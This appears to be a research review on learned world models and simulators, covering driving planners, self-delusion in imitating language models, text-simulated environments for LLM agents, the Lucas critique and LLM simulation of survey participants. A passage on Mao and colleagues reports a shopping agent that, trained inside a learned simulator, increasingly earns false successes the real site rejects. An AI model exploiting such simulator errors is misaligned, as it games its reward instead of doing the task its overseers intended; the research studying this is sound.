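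In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the car's own actions instead. They rebuilt nuScenes scenes in a photorealistic simulator and rotated, warped and jittered the paths planned by an existing driving program. They used the resulting data to train one network to correct the program's plans and another to estimate how well each plan would turn out. The overall driving scores of three programs rose from a range of 19.4–46.7 to a range of 60.0–67.0.

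The simulator's images are reliable only near the recorded path, so Lin and colleagues ended a simulated drive when it strayed too far from that path or its reward fell too low. This probably also removes many of the worst failures, which would bring back some of the survivorship bias. Scores for avoiding collisions improved less evenly than the overall scores. They rose from 56.9 to 76.4 for one program and from 68.4 to 75.4 for another, but fell from 71.3 to 70.8 for the third.

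In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) let bad driving continue so that the recordings would include its consequences. They recorded an expert program and 13 partly trained ones in the CARLA driving simulator, often with random noise added to their actions. They also scripted the expert to make two mistakes. It either keeps braking when it should set off, or brakes late, but only when it could still stop afterwards. The first set of recordings contains about 22 million steps and 30,566 collisions. At every step, the expert program supplied the action it would have taken and its estimate of how good the situation was. These labels show what the driver should have done, which accident footage does not.

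The world model receives a bird's-eye map from the simulator instead of camera images and predicts the next 1.6 seconds. The planner compares 270 action sequences at each decision. It scores each one by adding the predicted rewards and the value of the final situation, then subtracting a penalty for the predicted collision risk.

Learning the risk from recordings also makes the model depend on how the demonstrators drove. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model can learn that braking is a sign of an imminent crash and rate a plan as riskier because it brakes. Asthma seemed to protect patients in the hospital records for a similar reason. Qu and colleagues counter this by generating a copy of each recorded action sequence with more braking and penalising the model whenever it rates the copy as riskier. This rule assumes that more braking never increases the risk, which is sometimes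 wrong. In MetaDrive, a second simulator, the other cars replay recorded movements and can't react, so braking can cause a rear-end collision. Qu and colleagues turned the rule off there while the planner was learning from its own driving.

They tested the system in CARLA on 76 routes, three times each. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. From the third row down, each row adds one component to the row above.

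| System | Driving score | Collisions with pedestrians per 100 km | Collisions with vehicles per 100 km | Routes completed without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the expert's labelled actions | 0.647 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 38.6% |
| Planning with the world model | 0.620 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 38.2% |
| With the risk penalty | 0.702 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 50.4% |
| With training on its own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 57.5% |
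| Retrained with more pedestrian encounters | 0.801 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 61.8% |

Planning alone did no better than copying the expert's labels. Adding a penalty for predicted collisions clearly improved the driving, and training on the planner's own drives clearly improved it again. Before making the last change, the researchers found that only 2,896 of the 21,287 recorded collisions they analysed involved pedestrians. They then added 6.5 million steps, including some with scripted pedestrians who walk in front of the car. The rise in the driving score could be due to chance, but the improvement in the penalty for collisions and offences was statistically significant.

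These results don't show how much the staged failures contributed, because Qu and colleagues did not train a version on competent driving alone. DreamerV3, an established method that learns a policy inside a world model, scored 0.82 using the same recordings without the expert's labels, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80. It also hit pedestrians less often than SAFER, 1.1 times per 100 km. The recordings may therefore matter more than the labels or the planner. In MetaDrive, SAFER earned the highest reward of the methods compared, but it crashed in 31.4% of scenarios against an opponent designed to cause collisions, compared with 25.1% for the safest method.

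SAFER's collisions show how a planner can create a new survivorship bias. When Qu and colleagues replayed recorded collisions from the training data, the original risk model gave at least 95% of them a collision probability above 0.5 from one second before impact. The final system collided 68 times while moving on the test routes. In the last 1.6 seconds before those collisions, its risk model gave the chosen plan a probability above 0.5 in only about 5% of cases. The planner rejects plans that the model predicts will end in a crash, so the remaining crashes are mostly ones the model failed to predict.

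Qu and colleagues prove more generally that a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted score will on average overestimate that plan, even if the model's errors average out to zero for every plan. More recordings of other drivers may miss these errors, because other drivers don't make the same choices. The planner's own driving does include them. Training on it raised the driving score by 0.07 in the four towns where the planner practised, but did not improve the score in two towns where the planner had never driven.

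## Language models that predict people and act on the prediction

A driving model receives the planned path as a separate input, which keeps the planner's choices separate from other road users' behavior. A plain language model reads a single stream of text that mixes its own sentences with everyone else's. Because it learned from text by people who often knew what they were writing about, it can treat a sentence it has just made up as evidence that the sentence is true. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. They imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but when asked again it says cheeseburgers.

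### Opening a box by guesswork

Their prize-or-frog problem, with its two boxes and an expert who always opens the right one, reduces the error to one choice. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal chance. If the expert opens box 1, then

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

so P(prize | a=1) = 1. A program that imitates the expert without knowing θ picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one equally often. If it puts its own pick into the same formula, it also expects the prize with certainty. But a random pick carries no information about θ, so the correct calculation keeps both possibilities:

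P(prize | do(a=1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The error can sustain itself over many choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss should divide by three the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than arm 1. But a pull by the expert would multiply those odds by six, so an imitator that counts its own pull as the expert's doubles the odds for an arm that has just failed. In one of three simulated runs, such an imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it settled on the best one.

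The remedy is to learn from the results of one's own actions but not from having chosen them. After an action a with outcome o, the program should use

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

and leave out the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert chooses. All three simulated runs with this rule ended with the imitator pulling the best arm nearly every time.

A neural network can learn to do this through what Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*. The network predicts the expert's action, then takes its own. The expert says what they would have done in the same situation, and training raises the probability the network gives that answer. The expert must be able to respond during training, because recordings are not enough even if they include every possible sequence of events. Once the network departs from a recording, that recording no longer shows what would happen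 next, and another recording that begins with the network's action may come from a task with a different θ.

The remedy matters less when the context reveals most of what the expert knew. If the assistant has the restaurant's menu in its context, its own sentences add no information about the food. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference between observing and setting to be small in such cases and large when the context is ambiguous. For language models, they argue this from probability theory and did not test it on a real model.

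### Websites and laboratories made of text

Developers also use language models to simulate the environment in which another language model acts. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the text an environment would return after an agent's latest action, and whether the task was complete. The training recordings came from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and included its failures. A model with 7 billion parameters predicted the next response exactly 99.9% of the time in a simulated household and 98.6% of the time in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Its accuracy was 79% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site with a large catalogue.

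Li and colleagues tested whether the predictions stay accurate for other agents by letting each agent attempt tasks inside the model and then replaying its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate. In SciWorld, this ratio was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the difference to aimless actions by weaker agents, which lead to situations that GPT-4o rarely met.

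They then compared two smaller training sets for SciWorld. One contained 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o, and the other contained 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. The table shows success rates for agents that contributed to neither set.

| Agent | Real environment | Inside the GPT-4o-trained model | Inside the mixed model | Replayed from the GPT-4o-trained model | Replayed from the mixed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
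| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 5.6% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 32.3% | 51.3% | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 28.7% | 52.3% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 36.9% | 56.9% | 51.8% | 45.6% |

The average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 with mixed data, and Li and colleagues conclude that recordings from one expert are not enough. But most of that rise comes from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio went from 0.49 to 0.81. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 195 tasks, which would make this a gain of eight tasks. The average success rate of the replays hardly changed (33.3% and 33.7%). The benefit is clearer in the models' estimates of how often each agent succeeds. The GPT-4o-trained model underestimated all four agents, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, while the one trained on mixed data overestimated all four, by an average of 6.3.

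Planning with such a model can help even when its predictions are imperfect. In one test, WebShop agents used the model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it, and kept shopping if it predicted failure. With at most two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 62%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell back to 25.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour by changing the text it responds to. The rate may also have fallen because an agent that checks more purchases is more likely to get a bad one approved by mistake.

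These errors become more common when an agent trains inside the model. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a shopping agent in the WebShop model that Li and colleagues had released. After 30 rounds of training, 37 of 1,024 attempts were false successes, meaning purchases that the model accepted but the actual site did not. After 75 rounds there were 131, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The world model did not change, so the increase came from changes in the agent's behaviour. After 150 rounds the agent succeeded at 56.5% of test tasks, compared with 63.5% for one trained on the actual site.

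An agent that started on the actual site and then used it for a random half of its tasks reached 68.5%. It had scored 52.5% 30 rounds earlier, so its lead over the agent trained entirely on the actual site may be noise. False failures can also outnumber false successes, as in the simulated household, where Mao and colleagues found 97 false failures and 45 false successes.

They also found a more efficient way to correct the errors. Their training method compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that do better than the others. If the model wrongly accepts all eight, correcting it changes nothing, because the attempts are still tied. When the results are mixed, a single wrong one can change the scores of all eight. When the researchers could check only a quarter of the tasks, checking those where a correction would probably change the scores most led to 61.0% success, compared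 with 53.5% when they picked tasks at random.

Recordings of several actions taken from the same page address the problem more directly. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trained a model on such data to make predictions that distinguish an action's real result from the results of the alternatives. This improved the ranking of actions and raised the share of web tasks completed. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine-learning programs before they run, similarly keeps failed runs in its training data, because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important ones for a search to avoid.

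More varied behaviour does not always help. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that agents learned much less well after world-model training on random moves than on their own moves. This may be partly because the random moves came with one fixed sentence in place of the agent's reasoning.

Hidden causes are a separate problem. Suppose a clerk at an online shop updates the payment record and sends the parcel once a customer's bank has approved the order. A model trained only on the records learns that a parcel follows a payment update, so an agent that relies on the model and updates the record on its own will wrongly predict that a parcel will be sent. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* proves for a simple linear system that no amount of observational data can reduce this kind of error below a minimum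 size. The error can also grow as it passes to other parts of the system.

### When people adjust to the rules

A simulated shop responds to a click in the same way every time, but people may change their behaviour when they learn that the rules have changed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models governments used to compare policies ignored this, an argument now called the *Lucas critique*. These models predict the next state of the economy, y, from its current state, the government's measures x and chance events ε:

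yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here θ is a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how households and firms make decisions. Those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do, so θ changes if the government adopts a new rule λ for choosing its measures. Lucas therefore writes it as θ(λ).

In one of his examples, prices rise faster than firms expected, and each firm produces more because it mistakes part of the general rise for higher demand for its own product. Suppose prices normally rise by 2% a year, and each extra point of inflation raises output by half a percent. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above its trend. A model fitted to these data predicts that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output 1% above trend. But once firms expect 4%, they no longer mistake it for higher demand, and output returns to its trend.

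The resulting errors can be large. Lucas calculated how a tax credit for investment affects the amount of equipment that firms want to own. Firms that expect the credit to end soon hurry to buy while it lasts. With his figures, a credit that typically lasts one year and is then unavailable for five has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. An economist who assumed that firms saw every credit as permanent would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

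This differs from confounding because the old relation may correctly describe the effect of a surprise but not that of a lasting policy. Lucas therefore held that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. But he thought economists could forecast how people respond to rules that the government announces and people understand, if they could estimate how θ depends on λ. Many economists have tried to do this with models built on people's tastes and the available technology. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that the critique applies to those models too.

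### Simulated people in real experiments

Language models are trained on text about people living under many different rules. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that this makes them suitable for forecasting how a population will respond to a new policy. Researchers can test part of this claim by having a model predict the results of experiments on people.

The most encouraging result is from a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, which *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls the largest test of its kind. GPT-4 predicted the effects in a set of US survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so GPT-4 was not simply recalling results. The correlation was low for field experiments, which test people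 in everyday settings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with more errors on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from well-known economics papers, which may have been in the training data.

However, GPT-4 systematically exaggerated the size of the effects, partly because simulated people resemble one another too closely. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers. If the simulated answers have a third of the real spread, the same difference gives an effect size three times as large.

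Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to correct this. They generated virtual participants whose answers matched the published averages and spreads from 63 experiments, then trained the model on those answers. On experiments left out of training, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of effects. Its predictions of effect size were off by an average of 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general models. The size comparison covers only 25 effects from eight studies, and the training data for Chiron's underlying language model may have included descriptions of some of them.

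Models sometimes underestimate effects, so shrinking every prediction by a fixed factor would not solve the problem. In tests of alternative headlines by the website Upworthy, the raw predictions in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Calibrating them with human data closed the gap. The paper argues that nobody can in general confirm such a correction for a new intervention without measuring how people respond to it.

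Some errors have the same structure as the prize-or-frog problem. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked about 1,000 people whether they would buy each of 40 groceries at randomly chosen prices. Fewer people bought at higher prices, but with GPT-4o-mini as the customer, purchases first rose with the price and then fell. When the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt left out, it gave higher prices for competing products and for the customer's last purchase as the product's price rose. In shop records, a high price is evidence of an expensive shop or a general rise in prices, but a price that a researcher picks at random is not.

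Stating the price of a competing product created a new problem. In a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought it only if it cost no more than the competitor, as if nothing else mattered to them. Telling the model that the price was random worked better, and reduced the error for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o-mini's predicted chance of a purchase was originally off by 0.532 on average, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Describing the experiment reduced the error to 0.397. Training on the human answers reduced it to 0.134 for kinds of product left out of that training, and doing both reduced it to 0.113.

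Realistic answers are also poor evidence that a model predicts effects well. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models from 2024 and 2025, well behind current ones, to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' errors in predicting the messages' effects were about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

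Adding example answers from similar people to the prompt made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the predicted effects less accurate. The models predicted what people would do less accurately than what they would believe. Belief in climate change correlated with action at 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Li and Ji infer that the models partly guess people's actions from their attitudes.

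### Many demonstrators in one collection of text

Language models learn from many kinds of people, including some who guess and fail. Suppose half of the recordings with the two boxes come from experts who know where the prize is, and the other half come from people who pick at random. An opened box then holds the prize with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model trained on this mixture still overestimates the true chance of one half, but by less than a model trained only on experts.

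The model can do better if the text shows who is choosing. If a recording begins "she has not been told where the prize is", the model can rely on the guessers' records and predict one half. A frog in an earlier round would also identify a guesser. This is the main argument for expecting mixed text to reduce the problem. The pricing experiment supports it, because telling the model that the price was random indicated which kind of evidence applied.

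However, the same inference can produce errors when a model applies it to its own choices. If the model guesses and happens to find the prize, the probability that the person choosing is an expert rises from one half to two thirds, and the predicted chance of a prize in the next round rises to five sixths, even though the first success was luck. Ortega and colleagues also warn that such output will reinforce the errors if it enters the text used to train later models.

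It is easier to measure how well models can identify a particular person. Given someone's earlier answers or writing, Chiron predicted their other answers and choices with 50% average accuracy, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general models. Ye and colleagues argue that training models to give helpful and socially acceptable answers narrows the range of people they can imitate, even if the original training text was diverse.

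Even diverse text covers only some of what people do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people write about what they find worth describing, so models trained on their text learn only "partly inconsistent sketches" of the world. An experiment in *DynaWeb* (2026) suggests that broad knowledge does not replace records of the effects of actions. Agents that practised inside a general language model with 120 billion parameters completed far fewer web tasks than agents that practised inside a model trained on recorded web pages and actions.

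The gap is harder to fill when nobody has lived under the rule. Accounts from countries with different taxes show how people behaved under several values of λ, and a model might use them to estimate θ for a new value. Survey experiments hardly test whether it can, because they usually record one response to a single message or price, before people have had time to adjust. A stronger test would be to have a model forecast people's behaviour under an announced, lasting rule and compare the forecast with what they do a year or two later.
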